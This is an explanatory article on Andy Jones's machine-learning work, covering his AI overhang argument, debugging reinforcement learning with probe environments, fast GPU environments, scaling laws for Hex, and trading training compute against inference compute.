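# Andy Jones on scaling laws for board games and why AI safety needs engineers

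## Who is Andy Jones, and what did he do before joining Anthropic?

Andy Jones is a British engineer and machine learning researcher. Since 2021 he has worked at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Before that he worked independently in London, mostly on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He is known largely for two texts from 2021. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* reported experiments with the board game Hex that needed little computing power, and in his essay "AI Safety Needs Great Engineers" he argued that safety research on large models was short of engineers.

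The Hex paper lists a London address and no employer. Survival & Flourishing, a philanthropic fund, paid for the work. Jones's other independent projects included a tidier proof of a standard theorem in reinforcement learning, an animated explanation of a fast algorithm for simulating many bodies under gravity, and a small program that controls the fans on graphics cards. Many are tools he evidently needed himself and then gave away.

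At Anthropic, Jones has moved between projects as the company needed. He built much of its early infrastructure for reinforcement learning and for sandboxing (closed environments where a model can run code without touching anything else), led its work on multimodal models, which handle more than text, and worked on training large models. In *Horses*, a five-minute talk he gave in the summer of 2025 and posted that December, he recalled being one of the first researchers Anthropic hired. In 2024, a large part of his job was answering new colleagues' technical questions. Claude began answering some of them in December 2024, and six months later 80% of the questions he used to get had stopped. His X profile still listed him at Anthropic in May 2026.

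The talk fits the interests he lists outside his daily work. They include test-time compute, the science of AI, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) and the social effects of AI. The social effects he names are the future of work, the concentration of power, and what may happen when many people start leaving their decisions to AI assistants.

### Training, compute and scaling laws

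A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a program feeds it an example and measures how far its output is from the desired output. This difference is called the loss. The program works out which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss, then adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this process millions of times.

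In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation from an environment, chooses an action, and gets back a reward and a new observation. It learns from these rewards rather than from a list of desired outputs. Blopig's *An Introduction to the Basics of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes the theory as "take actions, get rewards, increase likelihood of high reward actions". Many agents contain two networks. The policy chooses actions, and the value network estimates how much reward will follow from an observation, so the program can tell whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

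All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation a system uses, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. Training a model requires train-time compute once, while each use of the finished model requires test-time compute, also called inference compute. The two can differ enormously. According to figures Jones used in 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost about $5 million in compute to train and then produced about 500 pages of text per dollar. At that rate, it would have had to write 2.5 billion pages before using it cost as much as training it.

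A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from a quantity such as compute, data or model size. It is usually a power law, *L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*), where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. If *b* is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. The law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extrapolate. Jones credits Hestness and colleagues with bringing the pattern to the modern field's attention in 2017, when they found that a language model's performance followed a power law in the size of its dataset. Later researchers added model size and then compute to the formula.

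If the line holds, a researcher who can afford only small models can still learn something about large ones, and a company can estimate how well a much bigger model would perform before paying for it.

### "Are we in an AI overhang?"

In late July 2020, weeks after OpenAI presented GPT-3, Jones considered that calculation from the company's side in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, which he posted on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk had long been discussed. The technology news site Slashdot ran an extract and described Jones as a London-based machine learning researcher.

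Jones used "overhang" to mean a period when people could build transformative AI but have not, because nobody has realised it is possible. When somebody does realise, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. He worried that 2020 was such a period. He thought the big technology companies could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than any in existence, and that GPT-3 would prompt Google, Facebook and their peers to start projects a hundred times larger, "with timelines measured in months".

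His argument was mostly arithmetic about budgets. GPT-3 used $5 million of compute, and he guessed that labour cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, and he rounded their combined spending to $100 billion. A model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would cost $500 million at unchanged prices. A budget of $1 billion would still be only 1% of the three companies' annual spending. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a product that was further from market.

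The price of compute could also fall. Jones measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. The $5 million estimate assumed Nvidia's V100 chip, at $10,000 each and 30 trillion operations a second. Spread over a year, one chip costs $27 a day, and a petaFLOPS takes 33 of them, so a petaFLOPS-day costs roughly $900, which Jones rounded to $1,000. A gaming card of the time, the RTX 2080 Ti, cost about $1,000 and could in principle perform 125 trillion operations a second on neural network calculations, which lowers the figure to about $25. Jones kept this as a lower bound but did not believe anyone could reach it, since otherwise GPT-3 would have come sooner.

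Jones thought money was the easy part, and most of the post covers other possible obstacles. He wasn't worried about data, because a model a thousand times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), and the world's 130 million books alone hold more than that. He wasn't worried about the cost of use either, since even at a thousand times GPT-3's size a page of output would cost $2. He was less sure about networking, because connecting 500,000 chips is a very different problem from connecting 500. He also worried about chip supply. GPT-3's hardware came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a single project a hundred times larger would use a whole quarter's worth, and several at once would exhaust the supply.

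The weakest part of Jones's forecast was its reliance on the scaling law, which had to hold well past the point where OpenAI itself expected the trend to break down. That point was around 10,000 petaFLOPS-days. At $1,000 each, that is $10 million, only twice what GPT-3 had cost, and a hundredfold scale-up of GPT-3 would exceed the limit by a factor of about fifty. Jones saw the problem but had no real answer. He suggested that the limit might come from the short text sequences in the original experiments, but thought it more likely that he was misunderstanding something.

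Readers also asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, had not already trained such a model. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in the comments that Google Brain and DeepMind, Google's two AI laboratories, did not believe in scaling the way OpenAI did. OpenAI was making a start-up's bet on an idea that its richer rivals could have copied at any time. This supports Jones's diagnosis, because an overhang in his sense exists only where belief is what's missing. But it also makes his timetable less likely, since large organisations can take years to change their minds.

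Nobody trained a language model on a hundred times GPT-3's compute within months. Two years later, a reader of *Are we in an AI overhang?* asked whether the two Google laboratories had embraced scaling, and was told that both had "moved enormously towards scaling". Jones had written "months" in the post's opening paragraph, although he also listed longer sequences, networking and chip production as problems that might each take more than months to sort out.

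If anything, Jones was too cautious about the scale of the money. By the time of *Horses*, he put worldwide spending on AI data centres at the equivalent of 2% of US GDP a year, and doubling repeatedly. That is around $600 billion. He had earlier thought that $1 billion might plausibly come from a combined budget one-sixth that size. The comparison is loose, because data centres serve users as well as training runs and the total covers many companies, but it leaves little doubt that the companies could find the money once they wanted to.

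### Debugging a system that learns

Jones was working alone with a few graphics cards and could not afford any of that spending. But he could make small experiments quick and trustworthy, and his guide to debugging reinforcement learning systems is about making them trustworthy.

Most software faults cause a crash or a plainly wrong answer, but a faulty reinforcement learning program usually runs to the end and learns badly, partly because errors spread. Suppose a programmer misaligns two lists, so that each action gets credit for the reward that belonged to the action before it. The value network then trains on false targets. The policy trains on the value network's false estimates and chooses worse actions, which take the agent into the wrong parts of the environment, where the next batch of training data is collected. Soon every number on the screen looks odd, and the programmer can't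 tell from them which line of code caused the problem.

Worse, the faulty program may still learn something. In many games good moves come in runs, so the reward for the previous action is a fair guide to the value of the current one. The agent improves for a while and then levels off at, say, half the score that correct code would reach. On a new problem the programmer doesn't know what that score would be, so the plateau could mean a bug, a hard task or a badly chosen setting, and the programmer may be tempted to spend a week adjusting settings.

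Randomness makes faulty code even harder to spot. Training starts from random parameters and involves random actions, all of which depend on a seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Suppose correct code solves a task on 70% of seeds and faulty code on 50%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes around ninety runs of each version. If each run lasts an hour, checking one change takes more than a week of computing. Jones therefore advises writing tests that finish in seconds and give the same result whatever the seed, so that one run is enough.

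He gets such tests from probe environments, which are toy problems so simple that correct code always solves them. Each one exercises so few parts of the program that a failure narrows the bug to those parts.

The simplest environment lasts one step and pays a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, so the only thing to learn is that the single observation has a value of 1. If the value network starts with an estimate of 0 and each update closes a fifth of the remaining gap, the estimate rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, and reaches 0.99 after twenty updates. An estimate stuck at 0 suggests that the updates never reach the network. If the estimate instead falls to −0.2, −0.44 and −0.73, the loss probably has a flipped sign.

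The estimate climbs towards 100 if the code overlooks the end of the episode. Reinforcement learning programs normally discount later rewards, for example by giving each step's reward 99% of the weight of the one before. When an episode ends there is nothing left to discount, so the correct target here is 1. Code with this bug adds 0.99 times its own estimate of what comes next. Because the next observation looks the same as the last, it ends up solving *V* = 1 + 0.99*V*, which gives 100. In a full-sized game, the same mistake would only make the agent somewhat worse.

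The sequence then adds one element at a time. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, part of the documentation for an open-source library, recommends Jones's guide and supplies ready-made probes that follow the same pattern. The constant reward is followed by one that depends on the observation, which shows whether the value network can tell two situations apart. Another probe adds discounting. The next keeps the observation fixed and makes the reward depend on the action, which tests the policy by itself, and the last makes the reward depend on both. In the library's example for one standard algorithm, each probe takes between 1,000 and 3,000 learning steps, which is very few by the field's standards.

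Failures are harder to diagnose on more complex probes. Failure on the constant-reward probe points to a problem with the value network's loss. According to AgileRL, failure on the last probe could come from the algorithm as a whole, the way the program batches its data, or poor settings. Even if an agent passes, a one-step toy environment cannot expose faults that appear only in long episodes or large networks.

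Jones devised the method for an earlier kind of agent, but AgileRL now includes probes for language models trained by reinforcement learning. In the easiest, the prompt never changes, and the model earns +1 if its reply contains a particular digit and −1 if it does not. A harder one shows the model a digit, and the correct answer is the remainder after division by three, plus one, so the answer for 7 is 2. The answer is always 1, 2 or 3, and the reward requires only that the right digit appear somewhere in the reply, so a model that always writes "123" earns full reward whatever digit it is shown. Some of the library's demonstration scripts therefore grade the finished model on exact matches, a stricter standard than the reward it trained on.

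### megastep and the million-frame environment

Jones had worked on speed, the other half of the problem, before he wrote about overhangs. The citation file for his software library megastep is dated 7 July 2020. According to its introduction, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *megastep* page, the library provides reinforcement learning environments that run at a million frames per second on a single consumer graphics card.

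The obstacle is how most programs divide the work. The environment, such as a game or a simulated robot, traditionally runs on a computer's central processor (CPU), while the neural network runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which is much better at doing the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once. At every step, the CPU computes what the agent observes and sends it to the GPU, which picks an action and sends that back. Each chip is idle part of the time while it waits for the other. *EvoRL* (2025), which describes a more recent framework of this type, attributes the slowness to these frequent, heavy data transfers between the two chips.

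Moving the environment onto the GPU eliminates the round trip. This helps only with many copies of the environment, because a GPU that simulates one game leaves nearly all of its capacity idle. When thousands of copies run in lockstep, one instruction advances them all, and the observations are already in the memory where the network needs them. If 4,096 copies share a million frames per second, each advances only about 244 steps a second, which is an ordinary speed for one game. Together, though, they give the agent as much play each second as one game running at one frame per second would give it in more than eleven days.

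*Jumanji* (2023), a later suite of GPU environments, includes an experiment that shows where the speed-up comes from. One task ran entirely on the CPU at first, then with the learning moved to the GPU, then the choice of actions, and finally the environment. Most of the speed-up came from moving the environment, which also ended the transfer of data between the chips.

The megastep library is a kit for making simulated spatial environments. Kandi's *megastep* page, an automatic index of the code, lists functions that generate random geometries, build scenes from them and display the result. The library never drew a large following. Ecosyste.ms counted 140 stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects they like, and the code was last changed in the project's first couple of years.

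The approach became common. Robot-control tasks that once took days on several machines now take minutes or hours on one GPU. A million frames per second is also possible without a GPU. Suarez (2025), in *PufferLib 2.0*, presented a dozen simple environments written in the fast programming language C, each of which exceeds a million steps per second on a single CPU core. He trained agents on them at 300,000 to 1.2 million steps per second with one consumer graphics card. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* raised the training speed to as much as 4 million. Those figures include the learning, while megastep's million covers only the environment, so a direct comparison understates the later systems' lead.

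Jones carried the habit of keeping everything on the graphics card into his next project. He said he chose Hex partly because it was easy to write as a fast, parallel GPU program. Chess and Go would have been much harder to write this way because of the minor rules they have accumulated.

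## Can experiments on small Hex boards predict results on larger ones?

Scaling laws usually extrapolate from small models to large ones on a fixed problem. In the Hex paper, Jones also varied the problem by changing the board size. He wanted to know whether someone who had trained agents only on small, easy boards could predict how much compute a larger board would need, and how well an agent would play with less.

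### A game that comes in sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. Each player owns one pair of opposite sides, and the first to join them with an unbroken chain of stones wins. Draws are impossible. The rules are the same on every board, so board size alone determines the difficulty. A 3×3 board has nine cells, each empty, black or white, which allows at most 19,683 arrangements, while a 9×9 board allows up to about 4×10^38.

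Jones's agents learned the game with AlphaZero, an algorithm from Google's DeepMind laboratory. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then looks ahead from the position, mostly exploring moves the network rates as likely and using the network's estimates to judge the positions it reaches. The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, so the program plays against itself using the search, records which moves the search rated highest and who won, and trains the network to predict both. The improved network makes the next round of searches better, and the resulting games become new training data. Training starts from random play and needs no human games.

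An agent that learns this way has only wins and losses against particular opponents, which Elo ratings turn into a scale. If one agent's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time and a lead of 400 means 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point can be set anywhere. Jones set it at perfect play, which he could do because the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. *MoHex 2.0* (Huang, Arneson and colleagues, 2013) describes the program as a tree-search player and the reigning Hex gold medallist at the Computer Olympiad. Weaker agents have negative ratings, and one rated −400 beats a perfect player about once in eleven games.

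### Two hundred models in 600 GPU-hours

Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. The largest had roughly eight million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. He also varied the length of the training runs and saved 2,800 snapshots of the models as they learned. Pairs of snapshots then played 1,024 matches, with each side moving first in half of them, because the first move is a large advantage in Hex. He used the resulting Elo ratings to draw the compute frontier for each board, meaning the best Elo any model reached at each level of train-time compute.

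Training took about 500 hours of GPU time and the matches another 100. One graphics card could have done all of it in 25 days. Jones saved the most computing time by keeping the rules of Hex, the tree search and the network all on the GPU, a habit he had formed with megastep. Using tiny networks also helped, and they were good enough. Training a perfect 9×9 player took a little under three hours on one RTX 2080 Ti, the gaming card from his overhang calculation.

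### One curve for seven boards

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, each board's frontier has the same shape. It is flat at first, while the agents play no better than at random. It then climbs in a nearly straight line until it reaches perfect play, where it goes flat again. Larger boards start lower and climb later, but they climb at the same rate. Jones could therefore describe all seven boards with five fitted numbers. If *b* is the board's width and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, then

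plateau = 570 − 270*b*

incline = 510 log₁₀ *C* − 430*b* − 4,400

and the predicted Elo is the incline, except that it cannot go below the plateau or above zero.

On a 9×9 board the incline reaches zero when 510 log₁₀ *C* equals 8,270, which puts perfect play at about 1.6×10^16 operations. An agent with 10^15 operations, a sixteenth as many, would have a rating of −620 and beat a perfect player about once in 36 games. Each extra row lowers the incline by 430 Elo, and making that up takes 430/510 of a factor of ten, so the compute needed for perfect play rises about sevenfold per row. The same arithmetic gives the other boards:

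| Board | Elo of random play | Operations before play improves | Operations for perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 4.9×10^10 | 1.4×10^11 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2.1×10^11 | 7.0×10^12 |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 8.7×10^11 | 3.4×10^14 |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 3.7×10^12 | 1.6×10^16 |

Performance might have jumped rather than changed smoothly, either when a network learned some key idea about the game or when the board became large enough for such an idea to matter. Jones had considered both possibilities and saw neither.

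Jones tested whether the formula, which fits all seven boards well, could also predict results on boards left out of the fit. He fitted it to the smaller boards alone and compared its forecast with the frontier he had measured on a larger one. The error fell roughly exponentially as he added boards to the fit. The table suggests why the smallest boards are poor guides by themselves. On 3×3, an agent goes from random to perfect play with only three times more compute, which leaves very little slope to measure, whereas on 7×7 the same climb covers a factor of nearly 400.

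Experimenting on small boards saves a lot of compute because the compute needed rises steeply with board size. According to the fitted formula, training a perfect player for each board size from 3×3 to 8×8 takes, in total, about a sixth of the compute needed to train one for 9×9. Stopping at 7×7 would take about a fortieth.

### Figures that do not match the table

Some of the numbers in the paper's text disagree with its fitted parameters. According to the text, each extra row multiplies the compute needed to beat random play by 4 and widens the gap between random and perfect play by 500 Elo. The parameters give a factor of about 2 and an increase of about 270 Elo. The plateau drops by 270 Elo per row and the incline by 430. The difference of 160 Elo moves the point where they meet by a factor of 10^(160/510), or 2.1, in compute.

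The parameters are a better guide than the text's figures, which also conflict with one another. Jones gives the slope as 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute. If the end of the climb moves by a factor of 7 per row and the start by a factor of 4, each row lengthens the climb by a factor of 7/4, which adds only about 120 Elo, not 500. An appendix to the paper gives the gap between random and perfect play on 9×9 as about 2,000 Elo, close to the 1,860 that the parameters imply. At 500 Elo a row, the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 would add 3,000 by themselves.

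Jones has acknowledged a bug in his code, involving a constant in the tree search that affects the balance between the network's first preferences and what the search has found. He thinks it probably affected the paper's results, and he left it in so that the code still reproduces them. The bug doesn't explain the mismatch between the text and the table, because both summarise the same matches. The numbers in the text may come from an earlier fit. The bug is more of a worry for the parameters themselves, since the slope and the sevenfold increase in compute per row might come out differently with a correct search.

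### Twice the compute, two-thirds of the games

Jones summarizes the slope by saying that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two-thirds of their games, as long as both are on the incline. The fitted slope gives a slightly higher win rate. Doubling compute adds 510 × log₁₀ 2, or about 154 Elo, and an agent with that lead wins 71% of the time.

Jones noticed that in a very simple game, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever holds the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player has a 200 in 300 chance of winning. Jones suggested that Hex might work similarly, with each agent holding a pool of strategies proportional to its compute and the best strategy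 winning, though he added that the agreement between the two games might be a coincidence.

The small difference between 67% and 71% matters more when the gap in compute is larger. An agent with ten times the compute wins 91% of the time in the toy game. The Hex slope implies that it wins 95%, so it loses about half as often. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, express this relationship as a power law. An Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so a straight line in Elo means that strength grows as a power of compute, with an exponent equal to the slope divided by 400. The exponent is 1 for the toy game, and they calculate about 1.3 for Jones's data.

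### Do other games follow the same law?

Hex is only one game, and a 9×9 board is small by Hex players' standards. The formula predicts that perfect play on an 11×11 board requires 8×10^17 operations, but this is hard to check because MoHex doesn't play perfectly at that size.

Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C by a predictable margin. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, and agents that learn by playing themselves can fall into similar cycles. Jones checked for this in an appendix and did not find enough of it to distort a scale that spans about 2,000 points.

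Neumann and Gros provide stronger reassurance from other games. They trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quadrants rotate. They had a perfect solver for Connect Four and made weaker opponents by adding randomness to its moves. When they recalculated the ratings from matches against these opponents, the relation between network size and Elo hardly changed.

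Neumann and Gros also found that Elo rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, right up to perfect play. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, even though a player has at most seven moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. At that exponent, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins only 59% of games, so the two-thirds found in Hex is not a general rule. Winning two-thirds takes about three and a half times the opponent's compute. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference from Hex, but suggested that it might come from the type of game, or from Jones varying both the depth and the width of his networks while they varied only the width. The bug in Jones's search is another possible cause.

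The Connect Four and Pentago experiments each used a single board size, so they could not test Jones's central claim that small problems predict large ones. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) came closer to testing it, although it covered single-player games, which have scores instead of opponents. Scores don't rise smoothly. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach 5 or 10 points, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. The researchers therefore rated each agent by the least compute that any model in the same family needed to match its score, and called this intrinsic performance.

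The measure makes performance on the frontier equal to compute by definition, so it cannot be used to forecast a score. Hilton and colleagues could still use it to study how performance depends on network size and the amount of play. They found power laws for both, and the exponents tended to be closer between the easy and hard modes of one game than between different games. In a separate toy task, they varied how far ahead the agent had to consider the effects of its actions. This mostly shifted the relation between compute and the best model size, without changing its exponent much. Similarly, the incline in Hex shifts on larger boards while its slope stays the same. The parallel supports Jones only weakly, because the exponents were uncertain and comparing two difficulty settings of a game gives little evidence about a long series of board sizes.

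### When larger networks play worse

The law breaks down in some board games. In *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neumann and Gros found that Elo rose with the logarithm of network size in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, as it did in Connect Four and Pentago. When they trained larger networks for *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the trend in Oware held only up to a certain size, beyond which bigger networks played worse. The same happened in checkers. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, because agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

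Neumann and Gros start their explanation with how often each position occurs. In many collections of data, the *n*th most common item appears about 1/*n* times as often as the most common one, a pattern known as Zipf's law. They found this pattern in AlphaZero's games, largely because of how games branch. Every game passes through the opening position, many share the next few, and almost none share a late one. According to one theory of scaling in language models, networks learn the most common tasks first, and larger networks also learn rarer ones. If the task frequencies follow a power law, the improvement with network size does too.

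AlphaZero fitted this account fairly well. Its agents judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common ones come early in the game and are the hardest to work out by search. Neumann and Gros also changed how much randomness the trained agents used when choosing moves, which altered how often positions occurred. The exponent linking network size to strength changed along with these frequencies, though not in the simple proportion the theory predicts.

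Oware and Checkers branch differently because players remove pieces as they go. The number of possible positions grows and then shrinks, and many games finish in the same few endings, which become some of the most common positions in the training data. In Oware, Neumann and Gros found that larger networks judged these endings better but judged openings worse. The largest network learned the openings early in training and then partly forgot them. Judging openings well matters more, because even a weak search can solve an ending with a handful of pieces, while a mistake in the opening can lose the game. The idea that this forgetting causes the reversal is still a hypothesis, and simply dropping late positions from the training data does not fix the problem. Still, it suggests that Hex was a good choice for Jones's experiments, because stones never leave the board and the number of possible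 positions keeps growing, much as it does in Connect Four.

### Forecasts at ten and a hundred times the compute

The most demanding test so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work, including Jones's, for fitting laws without properly validating their predictions. This is slightly unfair to Jones, who did use small boards to forecast results on large ones, but he did not fit a law at low compute and then test it with much larger training runs.

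Zheng and colleagues used results at small compute budgets to predict results at a larger one in Starpilot and in Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. Partly inspired by the Hex paper, they adapted Elo to single-player games. Every agent played the same 1,024 reserved levels, and for each pair of agents they counted the higher score on a level as a win. For each game, they fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings at budgets between 10^15 and 10^17 operations and extended it to 10^18. The lines predicted 1,152 Elo in Starpilot, where the best agents reached 1,111, and 2,043 in Craftax, where they reached 2,088. Lines fitted to the raw scores predicted much less accurately.

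At 10^19 operations, a hundred times the largest budget in the fit, the forecasts were about 80 Elo too high in both games. An agent as good as the forecast would beat the real one 61% of the time. That is accurate enough to plan an expensive run, but both errors were in the same direction and larger than at 10^18 operations, so the true curves may be starting to bend. The Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark, where the best published result had been 20.6%.

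Results from small runs could also be misleading in Craftax. At 10^14 operations a larger network beat a smaller one, at 3×10^14 the smaller one was ahead, and by 10^15 the larger one led again. Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the game's rules. On the first level an agent can earn rewards by fighting or by finding the entrance to a dungeon, which is harder but earns a larger reward. Agents first learned to fight, then stopped as they learned to find the entrance. Swapping one skill for another takes no extra capacity, so the smaller network had the advantage because it sees more of the game for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues left out the 10^14 runs when they fitted their rules for Craftax's training settings, and they doubt that one law covers every environment.

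## Can extra computing during use replace training?

The frontiers Jones drew for Hex include only training compute. An AlphaZero agent also uses compute every time it moves, and whoever runs it can adjust the amount by changing the size of the tree search. Jones had used 64-node searches both in training and in the matches that produced his ratings. Jared Kaplan, lead author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models and later a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that Jones measure the trade-off between the two kinds of compute.

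Jones took the snapshots he had saved while training on 9×9 boards and tested them with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. With one node, the agent doesn't look ahead and relies on the network's initial output. As the search grew, strength rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. Jones then worked out which combinations of training and search reached the same Elo. Each tenfold increase in train-time compute let him cut test-time compute about fifteenfold without losing strength, down to the minimum of one node.

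He had not expected the two to substitute for each other so easily. His explanation is that a search during play only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's judgement across every position it might meet. Search therefore takes far less compute than training, but the agent has to search again at the next move, whereas the benefit of training lasts.

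The rate comes from one game at one board size. The bug in Jones's tree search could also affect this rate more than it affects the training results. A corrected search might benefit more from each extra node, which would change the rate.

### When the extra training pays for itself

Suppose an agent plays with a 64-node search. If each node takes the same compute as before, Jones's rate implies that ten times the training would let the search shrink to 64/15, or about 4 nodes, at equal strength, and that about 34 times the training would replace the search altogether. In practice, the best agent at a larger training budget often has a larger network. If that network took twice as much compute to run, the saving from ten times the training would mean a search of about 2 nodes.

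Whether to buy the extra training depends on how much the agent will play. Let *T* be the original cost of training and *U* the total the owner would otherwise spend on use. The first plan costs *T* + *U* and the second 10*T* + *U*/15. They are equal when

*U* × 14/15 = 9*T*, so *U* ≈ 9.6*T*.

The extra 9*T* of training therefore reduces total compute if use would otherwise have taken more than about 9.6 times the original training compute. A second tenfold increase in training adds another 90*T*, but the compute needed for use is already fifteen times smaller, so the increase is worthwhile only if the original plan would have used at least about 1,450*T* during use. The original search would also need at least 225 nodes to allow two fifteenfold cuts.

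Language model developers face a similar choice, although they usually save compute by training a smaller network. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a developer who plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more data until it is just as good takes more compute to train but uses 17% less in total.

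### Who took the result up

Some early readers wanted to use the exchange rate for its original purpose, board games. In a forum discussion titled *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search*, one respondent recommended Jones's paper for calculating how much more training a network would need to play as well without search as it did with search.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI broadened the question in a 2023 report, *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. They compared several techniques, including tree search, and estimated how far each could stretch. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints their estimates in orders of magnitude, which convert to these factors:

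| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest opposite change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× |
| Tree search | 40× | 40× |
| Pruning (removing parts of a trained network) | about 10× | about 10× |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10× | 28× |

They had no figure for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their rule of thumb was that a technique can cut one kind of compute about tenfold if the other increases by somewhat more than tenfold. Jones's rate fits this rule. For tree search, they also found that the range of possible trades suddenly shrinks towards zero as a model nears perfect play.

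Epoch AI used the rule to explain why an AI company should spend roughly equal amounts on training and on use. A company that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on use could move to 10 and 10, cutting its total from 101 to 20 while maintaining performance. More generally, if *β* orders of magnitude of training compute replace *α* orders of inference compute, the company minimizes its total spending by putting a fraction *α*/(*α* + *β*) into training. At Jones's rate, *β* = 1 and *α* = 1.18, so training would get 54% of the budget. The argument assumes that the company can predict demand and can still trade one kind of compute for the other at its current scale.

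OpenAI made test-time compute a selling point in September 2024, when it announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for high school students, rises with the logarithm of the compute spent on reinforcement learning and also with the logarithm of the compute spent on thinking. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 exams. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

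The announcement does not mention Jones or suggest that his paper led to o1, but o1 led others to revisit his numbers. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, cited Jones along with Villalobos and Atkinson for the claim that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Ord later cited Jones and Epoch in *How Well Does RL Scale?* for a less favourable figure, that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes "roughly 1,000x" more inference. At Jones's own rate, it would take 15 × 15, or 225, times more.

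### Does the rate hold for language models?

Snell, Lee and colleagues published an early direct comparison in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), a month before o1 was released. With total compute held equal, a small model given extra test-time compute could outperform one 14 times larger, but only on problems where the small model already had some success. The best way to use the extra compute depended on the problem's difficulty. By adjusting the method to each prompt, they matched the benefit of generating many answers and picking the best, with less than a quarter of the compute.

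Later results involved much larger differences in model size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The result depended on the model, the checker that scored its reasoning, and the difficulty of the problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared strategies on eight openly available models and four sets of reasoning problems. No strategy was best in every case, but performance kept rising with the compute budget when each type of model used its best strategy.

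*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) has the closest match to Jones's measurement. It groups published test results by the models' estimated training compute and the number of tokens they produced. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but those token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

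Fourteen is close to Jones's fifteen, but partly by luck. Jones counted operations, and a larger model uses more of them per token. Under the standard recipe for training language models, ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many parameters. If these models followed it, the smaller ones used only about 4.5 times as many operations as the larger ones. The ratio also depends on the test. On one that requires reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found that models with a tenth of the training compute needed about ten times the tokens. Even the tenfold difference in training compute is an estimate, because most AI companies don't publish that figure.

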